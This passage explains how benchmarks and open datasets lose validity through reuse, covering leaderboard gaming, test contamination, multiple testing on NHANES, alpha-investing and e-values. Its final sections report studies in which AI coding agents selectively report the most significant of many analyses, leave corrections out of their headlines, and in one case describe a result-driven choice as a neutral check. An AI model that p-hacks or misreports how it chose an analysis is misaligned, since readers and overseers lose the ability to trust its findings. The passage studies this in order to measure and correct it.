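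### Replicated test sets and Kaggle competitions

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two public benchmarks for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger pictures in many more. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same picture sources and labelling instructions, and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

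Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The rest could come from an adaptivity gap, where researchers had fitted their models to the old test set, or from a distribution gap, where the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing old and new models. Researchers had chosen the later models after many more rounds of tuning, so these should have lost the most accuracy if adaptivity were the cause, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, a model with 93.5% accuracy on the old test set fell to 85.2% on the new one, while the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its lead grew from 4.9 points to 10.3. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either benchmark. When the team chose only the easiest of the new ImageNet candidate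 images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. These results are good evidence against serious overfitting, although the comparison would miss overfitting that affected old and new models equally.

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of harder images because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

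In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two percentage points in either direction. Five had larger differences, but one of these had a non-random split, and the others had very small test sets or data from only seven people. In the four largest competitions, the difference among the top 10% of submissions was at most about one point. The most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. By the formula, one person who used all those submissions for the random-classifier attack would have scored 62% on pure noise.

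A finer statistical test found more small discrepancies than chance should produce, especially among the top submissions. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that mild overfitting had probably occurred but did not change the outcomes. They tentatively suggested using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

One proposed explanation for these results is that competitors, like the Ladder, ignore small differences in score. Another is that the models are similar. Horia Mania and colleagues, in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), found that image classifiers tend to give the same answers on the same images. Testing a thousand similar models therefore amounts to far fewer than a thousand independent tests, as does searching overlapping mass windows in a bump hunt. More accurate models also have less room to disagree, so a test set can stay reliable for longer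 as models improve.

### Selective submission, contamination and reuse

Language-model benchmarks can give inflated scores for three different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

| Cause | What the developer does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Selective submission | Tests several versions and publishes only the best score | Publish every score, or retest the chosen version |
| Contamination | Trains on the test questions, perhaps by accident | Use new or secret questions |
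| Adaptive reuse | Changes the model in response to earlier scores | Limit the feedback, or use a new test set |

A new set of questions removes the effects of all three, so we can't tell from a lower score which one was responsible. The score may also be lower because the new questions are harder.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how companies chose which scores to publish on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only one. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the published score by about 100 points, enough to turn an even match into a 64% chance of winning. The best of ten normally distributed scores is on average only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain this large requires widely varying scores, and part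 of that variation could reflect real differences in quality. But the paper also reports gains in experiments on the live site with identical versions, and those gains can only be chance. Scores can rise this way even if no test questions leak, because the versions compete on new votes, and even if the developer learns nothing from earlier scores.

Contamination can raise scores much more because the model can memorise the answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately trained small, old language models on public test questions. One of them scored 92% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 80.9% for the best model on Stanford University's HELM Lite leaderboard. Another scored 92.2% on medical exam questions, compared with 86.3% for the leader. Neither did comparably well on other questions. A secret test set would have prevented this,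 but it would not stop the random-classifier attack, which needs only the scores.

Two studies from autumn 2026 isolate the effect of reuse and at first seem to disagree. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, 2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate. They then compared the combination that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate validation data.

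Choosing on the test set raised reported accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small benchmark for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In almost half the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same settings. If every developer chose settings on the test set, the rankings would barely change. Fregonara and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set, provided they say so.

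That advice works only if everyone follows it. On MRPC, the seventh-place model would move up to fifth if only its developer tuned on the test set. The experiment also leaves out adaptive tuning. Random search picks all 30 combinations without using earlier scores, so the experiment measures only the modest effect of choosing the best from a fixed list. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that use earlier scores, including manual tuning, could overfit more.

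Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested a deliberate attack. They created thousands of "routers", each of which randomly sends each question to one of two existing language models. After seeing the published scores, they combined the promising routers by majority vote. They compared a leaderboard that publishes only new overall records with one that publishes task-by-task scores for any router that no earlier submission beats on every task. The table shows how often the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

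| Benchmark | Overall records only | Task-by-task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

The router never ranked first on the held-out questions. Task-by-task scores help the attacker because a submission can be best in many ways, so the leaderboard reveals new information far more often. This weakens the argument that researchers are safe because they respond only to clear improvements.

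Allouah and Duchi also proved how large a test set has to be if users can weight the tasks as they like. With a fixed number of tasks, the required size grows with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions. If the number of tasks grows in proportion to log k, the required size can grow to the order of √k, the same limit as for general adaptive queries. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, though the required sizes also depend on constant factors.

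Publishing a score only when it improves on earlier ones by a margin reduces false winners but withholds information. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of half a percentage point under some weighting of the tasks reduced the rate of false winners from 93% to 67%. A larger margin reduces the rate further but also hides real improvements. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development produces false winners, since their attack was designed to exploit the feedback, while most developers are trying to build a better model.

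## Many research teams testing one public dataset

When separate research teams test hypotheses on the same public dataset, nobody knows how many tests they have run in total, whereas developers who tune a model on a test set can at least count how often they have used it. Each research team may correct properly for its own tests, but the number of false discoveries depends on the tests run by all the teams, and journals mostly publish positive results.

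### Tests that no paper reports

Suppose 200 teams use the same health survey, each team tests one hypothesis at a threshold of 0.05, and all 200 hypotheses are false. About 10 teams will get a significant result by chance. Each of them ran only one test, so they have nothing to correct for and publish the result. The other 190 or so don't publish. Readers then find about 10 papers that each report a single test, a p-value below 0.05 and a false finding.

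If a single team had run all 200 tests, its paper would show 10 positive results out of 200, the number expected from chance alone. A Bonferroni correction would have set the threshold at 0.00025, and the team would have had at most a 5% chance of reporting any positive result.

Two hundred teams that each recruited their own participants would also produce about 10 false findings. Sharing the data increases that number because each additional test takes almost no time or money, so researchers run far more of them. A team that checks a published result on the same data will find the same chance pattern, so its agreement adds no evidence. Teams that pick hypotheses after reading earlier papers on the same data are reusing the data adaptively, as developers do with a test set.

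Published p-values can help readers judge whether the reported effects are real. When there are no real effects, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only about one in 50 of those below 0.05 is also below 0.001. Well-powered studies of real effects produce a much larger share below 0.001.

### Correcting tests in order of arrival

*Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a researcher tests two relationships in one dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.025, only the first is significant. If a second researcher had run the second test later, each would have used a threshold of 0.05, and both results would have been significant.

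Thompson and colleagues argue that, as a rule of thumb, if tests would need a joint correction when one team runs them together, they also need one when several teams run them years apart. Otherwise a team could avoid any correction by waiting between tests or by giving each test to a different colleague.

The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections require the full list of tests, which nobody has while teams are still adding to it. Thompson and colleagues compared three procedures that set each test's significance threshold using only the tests run so far.

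- **α-debt** divides 0.05 by the number of tests so far, including the new one.
- **α-spending** gives all the tests a total budget of 0.05, and each new test uses half of what remains.
- **α-investing**, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, lets the budget grow. In the version tested, each threshold α is half the current budget. If the result is not significant, the budget falls by α/(1 − α). If it is significant, the budget rises by 0.05.

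The table applies them to six invented p-values. An asterisk marks a significant result.

| Test | p-value | α-debt threshold | α-spending threshold | α-investing threshold | α-investing budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.0244 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0250* | 0.0125* | 0.0122* | 0.0744 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.0167 | 0.0063 | 0.0372 | 0.0357 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.0125 | 0.0031 | 0.0179 | 0.0175 |
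| 5 | 0.001 | 0.0100* | 0.0016* | 0.0088* | 0.0675 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.0083 | 0.0008 | 0.0338* | 0.1175 |

α-spending keeps the chance of any false discovery at or below 5%, but its thresholds soon become tiny. α-investing is a form of online false-discovery control, where "online" means that each decision comes before the later results are known. It keeps the expected number of false discoveries at or below 5% of the expected number of all discoveries plus one. This holds only if each p-value is still valid given the earlier results, which may not be true when teams choose their hypotheses after reading what others found in the same data.

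α-debt has no fixed limit on errors. Over 100 independent tests of false hypotheses, its thresholds add up to 0.26, and the chance of at least one false discovery is about 23%. Without any correction it is over 99%. When Thompson and colleagues simulated 100 such tests 1,000 times, uncorrected testing almost always produced a false positive, while α-spending and α-investing stayed below 5%.

They also tried the procedures on the Human Connectome Project, an open dataset with brain scans of about 1,200 people. They tested 182 behavioural measures against the thickness of 68 brain areas, as if a different team had studied each measure. When each imaginary team applied a Bonferroni correction for only its own 68 tests, the teams made 30 findings in total. Correcting for all 12,376 tests left two. With the teams in random order, α-debt left an average of 2.8 findings, α-investing 0.5 and α-spending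 0.3.

Thompson and colleagues think most of the additional findings are false, which may be too pessimistic. If no real relationships existed, at most nine of the 182 teams would have had a positive result on average after correcting for their own tests, but 29 did. Some of the additional findings may be real relationships too weak to survive a correction for 12,376 tests. But many behavioural measures overlap, so one chance pattern could have produced several findings.

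### Whether it should matter who tested first

All three procedures make a team's threshold depend on what other teams did earlier. In the table, the fourth and sixth tests have the same p-value, 0.03, but under α-investing the sixth is significant and the fourth is not, because the fifth test produced a significant result. Someone deciding whether to believe the two results has no reason to treat them differently.

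The argument about delays and colleagues justifies correcting the tests jointly, but not holding later teams to stricter thresholds. In simulations with some true effects, all three procedures detected more of those effects when they were tested early. Testing them late reduced detections least under α-debt, because its thresholds shrink most slowly.

These thresholds are better treated as a way of rationing errors than as a measure of evidence. Readers who want to weigh the evidence can ignore the order of the tests and correct all the known ones together. Some findings that were significant when published would then lose their significance.

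The procedures also affect how researchers behave. α-spending penalises the team that collected the data, because its first test has to meet a threshold of 0.025 instead of 0.05. α-investing rewards anyone who tests a relationship already known to be real, since each success adds 0.05 to the budget.

Missing records cause the most harm under α-investing. If the 10 lucky teams in the first example recorded their successes and the other 190 recorded nothing, the budget would rise from 0.05 to 0.55, and the next team's threshold would be 0.275. α-debt uses only the number of tests, so an incomplete count makes it too lenient but still better than no correction.

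### The surge of papers from NHANES

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a real dataset much like the one in the 200-team example. The US government interviews and examines about 10,000 people in each two-year round, and anyone can download the results. The latest release has over 700 variables, which can be paired in about 245,000 ways. If no two variables were related, testing every pair at the 0.05 threshold would give about 12,000 significant results.

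Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 NHANES papers that each linked one factor to one health condition. Journals published an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Depression was the condition studied most often, with 28 papers linking it to factors such as vitamin C intake, blood cadmium and dental health. None of the papers corrected for the tests in the others. Suchak and colleagues corrected the 28 p-values together using the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which allows for any dependence between tests. Only 13 associations remained significant.

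This correction doesn't account for the tests that teams ran and never published. It removed 15 associations only because it allows for dependence between tests. Benjamini-Hochberg sets a threshold of 0.05 for the largest p-value on a list and keeps every result if that p-value is below it. The largest here was 0.044, so Benjamini-Hochberg would have kept all 28.

The figure of 13 may still be about right. If teams had tested between 94 and 325 factors against depression, and all the unpublished results were non-significant, Benjamini-Hochberg would have kept the same 13. Chance alone is also a poor explanation for the whole list. Thirteen of the p-values are 0.002 or lower, but if all the results were due to chance, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and only about one would be that low.

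Even after researchers correct for the number of tests, an association that is real in the data can be misleading. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found three papers reporting that people with low vitamin D are more likely to be depressed. A more careful analysis of NHANES had found that the association disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and for whether people could afford enough food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations, while the more careful analysis had two.

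Some teams may also have chosen which years of data to use after seeing the results. A team with ten consecutive survey rounds can choose from 55 unbroken ranges of years. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, only four used all the years available. Two of the 14 studied its link with diabetes, one using 2003–2018 and the other 2017–2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. The teams may have had good reasons for these choices, but Suchak and colleagues object that the papers gave none.

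### Repeated papers and other databases

Maupin and colleagues also looked for NHANES papers that studied the same factor and the same condition in nearly the same population. They found 411, covering 156 pairings of factor and condition. The count rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. Their participants came from the same survey, though a reader could mistake the papers for six independent confirmations.

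The evidence that AI caused the surge is indirect. The surge coincided with the spread of language models, and the papers follow templates that a model could easily fill in. However, most of the increase from four papers a year to 33 in 2022 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. Ready-made software for downloading and analysing NHANES data was already available before then.

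As a test, Maupin and colleagues had language models rewrite published NHANES papers with altered numbers. Each rewrite took about two hours, including manual corrections. A leading plagiarism checker matched no more than 5% of the text, the usual warning level, to any single source. Paper mills, companies that sell authorship of mass-produced papers, could work this way, but the experiment doesn't show how many do.

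The surge extends beyond NHANES. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) started with 36 health datasets and compared the number of papers using them in 2025 with a forecast based on 2014–2022. For nine datasets, the number of papers exceeded the forecast's 95% interval and the papers showed signs of mass production, such as increasingly similar titles. The nine include UK Biobank, which has health and genetic data on half a million volunteers, and the US database of reported drug side effects.

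The number of papers using the nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast. That excess is not a count of false or fraudulent papers. For example, UK Biobank released new data during the period, which would have attracted honest researchers too. Spick and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish paper mills from individuals who use language models on their own.

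### Testing again as new data arrive

NHANES recruits new participants for each round, so researchers can test the same hypothesis again every two years, and each test is another chance of a false positive. Clinical trials have a similar problem when doctors check the results while patients are still joining. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is 14%.

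Group-sequential methods prevent this by setting a stricter threshold for each planned look. The table shows two standard sets of thresholds for five looks. Both keep the overall two-sided false-positive rate at 5%.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early. O'Brien-Fleming limits allow an early stop only for overwhelming evidence, but they leave the final threshold close to 0.05, which is why many researchers prefer them. If researchers can't schedule the looks in advance, they can instead fix how much of the 5% they may use by each stage of data collection. Trial statisticians call this alpha spending too, although here the 5% covers repeated tests of one hypothesis.

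### E-values

An e-value is a measure of evidence that stays valid however often researchers look and whenever they stop. Grosso and colleagues define it as a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. Rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 20 is therefore a valid test at the 5% level.

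The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under a specific alternative divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. For example, the null hypothesis might be that a coin is fair, and the alternative that it lands heads 60% of the time. The e-value starts at 1. Each head multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1.

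This is like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis in a fair game. No rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable on average. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20. If that happened more than one time in 20, the gambler would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible. The chance of reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the game lasts. With an ordinary p-value, however, someone who keeps collecting data and checking will eventually see a value below 0.05 even if the null hypothesis is true.

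Tests based on e-values have less power than those based on p-values. If 60 of 100 coin tosses are heads, the one-sided p-value is 0.028, but the e-value is only 7.5. If 120 of 200 tosses are heads, the e-value rises to 56.

E-values from independent data can be multiplied. If a team found e-values of 3, 4 and 2 for the same hypothesis in three survey rounds with different participants, the product would be 24, enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. The team could decide after each round whether to continue. E-values from the same participants can't be multiplied, because they aren't independent, but their average is still an e-value.

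Even with e-values, testing more hypotheses raises the evidence needed for a discovery. If 200 teams each test a different hypothesis on one dataset, and 199 of them get an e-value near zero, the remaining one must reach 4,000 to bring the average to 20. The e-value version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works under any dependence between the tests, but like averaging, it requires knowing how many hypotheses were tested. With 200 hypotheses and a false discovery rate of 5%, a single discovery needs an e-value of 4,000, while ten discoveries need e-values of only 400 each.

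### Who could keep the record

The data provider is well placed to keep a shared record of tests, because every team must get the data from it. Thompson and colleagues suggest that repositories list the known tests of each dataset and the variables used, but note that an exact count of tests would require restricting access. Suchak and colleagues propose giving each user an account number to quote in publications.

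The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which runs NHANES, has not taken on this role. In a January statement, NCHS (2026) noted that US law requires federal agencies to make data public by default. NCHS leaves oversight of analyses to the researchers and to the institutions that publish them.

UK Biobank lists researchers' aims on its website. Researchers must apply for access to the data and quote an application number when they publish. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, checked 321 papers on topics already associated with formulaic research. They found no valid number for 7% of the papers, and 25% had drifted substantially from the registered aims. The share that drifted rose from 12% in 2021 to 28% in 2025. UK Biobank doesn't publish the changes it approves, so some teams may have had permission. Even a complete list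 of aims would not show how many tests researchers ran.

The *Journal of Global Health* now asks authors to list similar papers on the same dataset and explain how they corrected for multiple testing (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*). This should reduce duplicate papers, but journals see only what authors submit, so the 190 unpublished tests in the first example would not appear on anyone's list. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* notes that a language model can also write the explanations the journal asks for.

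Other publishers have gone further. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based only on NHANES without additional research. PLOS's own policy statement is milder and describes common standards for the research question and the age of the data.

If findings must be confirmed in an independent dataset, nobody needs to count the original tests. If the 10 teams with false positives each repeated their test on new participants at the 0.05 threshold, an average of 0.5 false findings would survive. But confounding can recur in the second dataset, and for some questions no second dataset exists.

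Thompson and colleagues also propose a grace period, in which the provider describes a dataset and researchers register their analyses before the data are released. NHANES could do this with every new round. If 500 teams each registered one test before a release, everyone would know that the Bonferroni threshold was 0.0001, and no team would gain by being first.

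## When an AI agent chooses which analysis to report

An AI agent can run 200 tests on one dataset and report only the strongest result, which recreates the problem of 200 separate teams within a single analysis. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether the data contained any interesting patterns. Within minutes the agent had tested every pair of variables and led with the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). A dataset with 11 variables has 55 pairs, enough for chance to produce about one p-value that small.

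*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used such agents. Among the economists surveyed, the share was 39%.

### Correct code and an invalid p-value

An agent asked about the effect of a higher minimum wage might look at employment among teenagers and adults, then report a test only on the group whose employment changed more. Its code and its description of the test can be correct, but its p-value has the same flaw as the p-value from the analyst who chose between men and women after seeing the data.

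Even a mild preference for low p-values can nearly double the false-positive rate. In an example from Gunsilius and colleagues, an agent reports a particular analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports a different one. If there is no effect, the agent reports the analysis half the time. Among those reports, the share with a p-value of 0.05 or less is 2 × 0.05 − 0.05², or 9.75%. This matches the false-positive rate in the example of men and women, although this agent never looks for the smallest p-value.

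A reviewer who checks the code would find nothing wrong. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that agents had chosen and ran them on new simulated data that contained no effect. Between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, about the rate expected by chance. The same kind of program gave far more false positives on the data the agent had used to choose it.

### Four agents asked for a compelling finding

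To measure this, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an invented employment programme with 2,000 participants. Each dataset had nine outcomes, such as earnings and distress, measured after six and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. The instructions fixed the type of regression and left the agent to choose the outcome, follow-up time, participants and control variables.

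According to the prompt, the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agent was to explore the data as it saw fit, explain its choice and discuss the alternatives it had considered. The prompt did not include a request for a significant result.

| Agent | Main finding significant | Significant, with no concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|
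| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 19% |

Measuring the nine outcomes at two follow-ups gives 18 obvious tests. If these were independent, at least one would be significant in 60% of datasets. An agent that finds a significant result in 98% of datasets must also be searching through subgroups or control variables.

The last column combines two of the paper's results. A separate model read the first 800 characters of each significant report, with the statistics hidden, and judged whether they gave a concrete reason to doubt the finding. Calling the finding exploratory did not count. The agents differ much more on this measure than in their rates of significance. Most of the significant Claude reports opened by saying that the finding failed a correction or was consistent with chance, so a person reading them would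 see the warning, but software that collected only the p-values would miss it.

The problem also appears with real data. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published studies, on a workplace wellness programme, financial information for mothers, and ethical shopping. They shuffled the treatment assignments in the first two and added an imaginary treatment to the third, so that no treatment had any effect. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding in 97% of 102 such datasets.

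### Why the agents' own corrections failed

Nobody told the agents to correct for multiple testing, but they often did. The table covers only their significant findings.

| Agent | Tests it said it had run (median) | Applied a correction | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 342 | 100% | 7% |
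| Claude Opus 5.5 | 378 | 96% | 10% |

The corrections rarely reached the headline, and the p-value that an agent returned as its result was never the corrected one.

A more basic problem is that Bonferroni and Holm corrections need a list of tests fixed before anyone sees the data. An agent counts the tests it ran, but it would have run different ones on different data. Gunsilius and colleagues show this with data from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared employment at 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. GPT-6.1-Sol found an effect with p = 0.027, counted 26 tests, and applied Holm's method, which raised the p-value to 0.70.

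Rerunning the agent on random subsets of the restaurants gave counts from 6 to 194. Rerunning it on copies of the full dataset with the states shuffled gave counts from 12 to 1,252. Across the reruns on subsets, the agent reported 129 distinct analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for 38 or more would raise the p-value of 0.027 to 1. The agent's original list of 26 was therefore too short to guarantee a valid correction, but correcting for even those 26 raises the p-value to about 0.70, so the finding is no longer significant.

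Such corrections can also discard real effects. In 49 simulated trials where the programme did raise employment, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and made no correction in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 effects, while a correction based on how the agent selects that analysis kept 39. Whether a finding survived depended partly on whether the agent happened to apply a correction in that run.

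### Replaying the agent

A human analyst who has seen the data can't forget them and start again, but an agent can. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how strongly an agent's choice depends on the result:

1. Run the agent once on the full data, and save its program and its p-value, p.
2. Draw many random subsets of the data, such as a tenth of the participants each.
3. Run the saved program on each subset. Put the subsets where it gives a p-value of p or less in a "favourable" group and the rest in an "unfavourable" one.
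4. Give subsets from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, one each, with the original prompt.
5. After each copy has committed to an analysis, show it the original one and ask whether the two have the same statistical model and null hypothesis.

Let a₁ be the share of copies that choose the original analysis on favourable subsets, and a₀ the share on unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is

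p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

This formula follows from Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, a fraction p of datasets are favourable, and the agent chooses the analysis on a fraction a₁ of them. The formula gives the fraction of favourable datasets among those on which the agent would choose this analysis. If a₁ and a₀ are equal, the choice does not depend on the result and the p-value stays the same.

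In the restaurant study, GPT-6-Luna reported that the higher minimum wage had increased employment by about three workers per restaurant, with p = 0.025. Copies of the agent chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsets and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is 0.043, or 1.7 times the original.

The subsets have to look like real datasets. Sampling with replacement would duplicate some participants, which an agent might notice. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data, and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. Gunsilius and colleagues then changed the documentation to match each subset.

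### How well the correction works

The corrected p-value is uncertain because it is estimated from a limited number of replays. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore declare a result significant only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

| Data with no effect | Datasets | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
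| Simulated, with a known selection rule instead of an agent | 400 | About 22% | 4.2% |
| Simulated employment trials | 99 | 98% | 5.1% |
| Real data with a shuffled or invented treatment | 102 | 97% | 5.9% |

The two agent rates are based on five and six false positives, so the true rates could be between about 2% and 12%, which is still a large improvement. In another check, Gunsilius and colleagues told GPT-6-Luna to follow fixed selection rules, for which they could calculate the exact p-value. For the most selective rule, the method corrected a p-value of 0.026 to 0.366, close to the exact value of 0.350.

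The correction reduces statistical power. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets and the corrected test in 49%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. Part of the loss comes from the agent's choice of analysis. In 12 of 99 datasets with the smaller effect, it picked an outcome that the programme had not changed.

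Splitting the data in half, as in anomaly searches, is a simpler alternative to replay. By a rough calculation, splitting would detect the two effects about 51% and 86% of the time if the agent chose the right outcome. The agent would choose wrongly more often with only half the data to explore, so replay probably has slightly more power. But splitting needs one agent run instead of hundreds, and its validity doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. Replay is most useful when an agent has already seen all the data.

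### Agents that selected and one that did not

Gunsilius and colleagues replayed four agents on the restaurant data. They asked each agent for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify. This prompt encouraged selection more openly than the one for the employment trials.

| Agent | Reported p-value | Chosen again, favourable subsets | Chosen again, unfavourable subsets | Corrected p-value |
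|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.041 |

None of the three GPT results remains significant, because even GPT-6-Luna's has an upper limit of 0.052. In its replays, the agent could measure employment in several ways, such as counting all staff or leaving out managers. It chose each measure at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result. Reviewing models still judged at least 98.5% of these analyses methodologically sound.

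Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no selection. In 97% of replays it declined to lead with the most compelling result, explaining on the full dataset that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It might have been repeating a well-known analysis, since it mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of replays. When Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data and ran it again, it still did not select. However, the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the employment trials, so its good behaviour on this task does not guarantee that it will behave well on others.

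An agent's account of its own choices is not reliable evidence of how it made them. In a test with survey data on immigration and welfare, the prompt came from an imaginary pro-immigration think tank that wanted the "most compelling finding" for a policy discussion. GPT-6-Luna decided at the start to look at six outcomes, and its log described its later regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But it then chose to report the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". In replays, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result looked favourable as it was overall. Correcting for this raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the result stayed significant.

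### What the replay correction assumes

The method works for any agent, but it relies on several conditions:

- The researcher wrote the prompt without using the data. Someone who reads the first result, rewords the prompt and tries again has added a selection step that replaying the final prompt can't detect.
- The p-value would be correct if the analysis had been fixed in advance, and the agent describes and compares analyses accurately.
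- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries. Time series and spatial data need a different method.
- The agent has a reasonable chance of choosing the same analysis again. An open request such as "find me something interesting" can lead to a different analysis every time. In 19 of the 99 employment trials, no replay chose the original analysis, so there was no estimate and the result counted as non-significant.
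- The agent's choices depend on the results in the same way in small subsets as in the full data.

The last condition is the hardest to check. A rival effect may be strong enough to influence the agent's choice among 2,000 participants but too weak to detect among 200. The subsets would then give the wrong correction, and more replays would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. The theory also requires each subset to be a small fraction of the data, but the subsets in the restaurant and immigration applications included more than a third of the restaurants and countries. Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method only at the 5% level, so its reliability for a claim at five sigma is not yet established.

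### Agents with opposing beliefs

An agent can also select results that fit a belief. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents personas with opposing views on four questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents had one persona and 20 had the other. All used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same data.

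Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. On all four questions, the effects the agents reported differed in the direction of their personas' beliefs. On immigration, the two groups tended to reach opposite conclusions.

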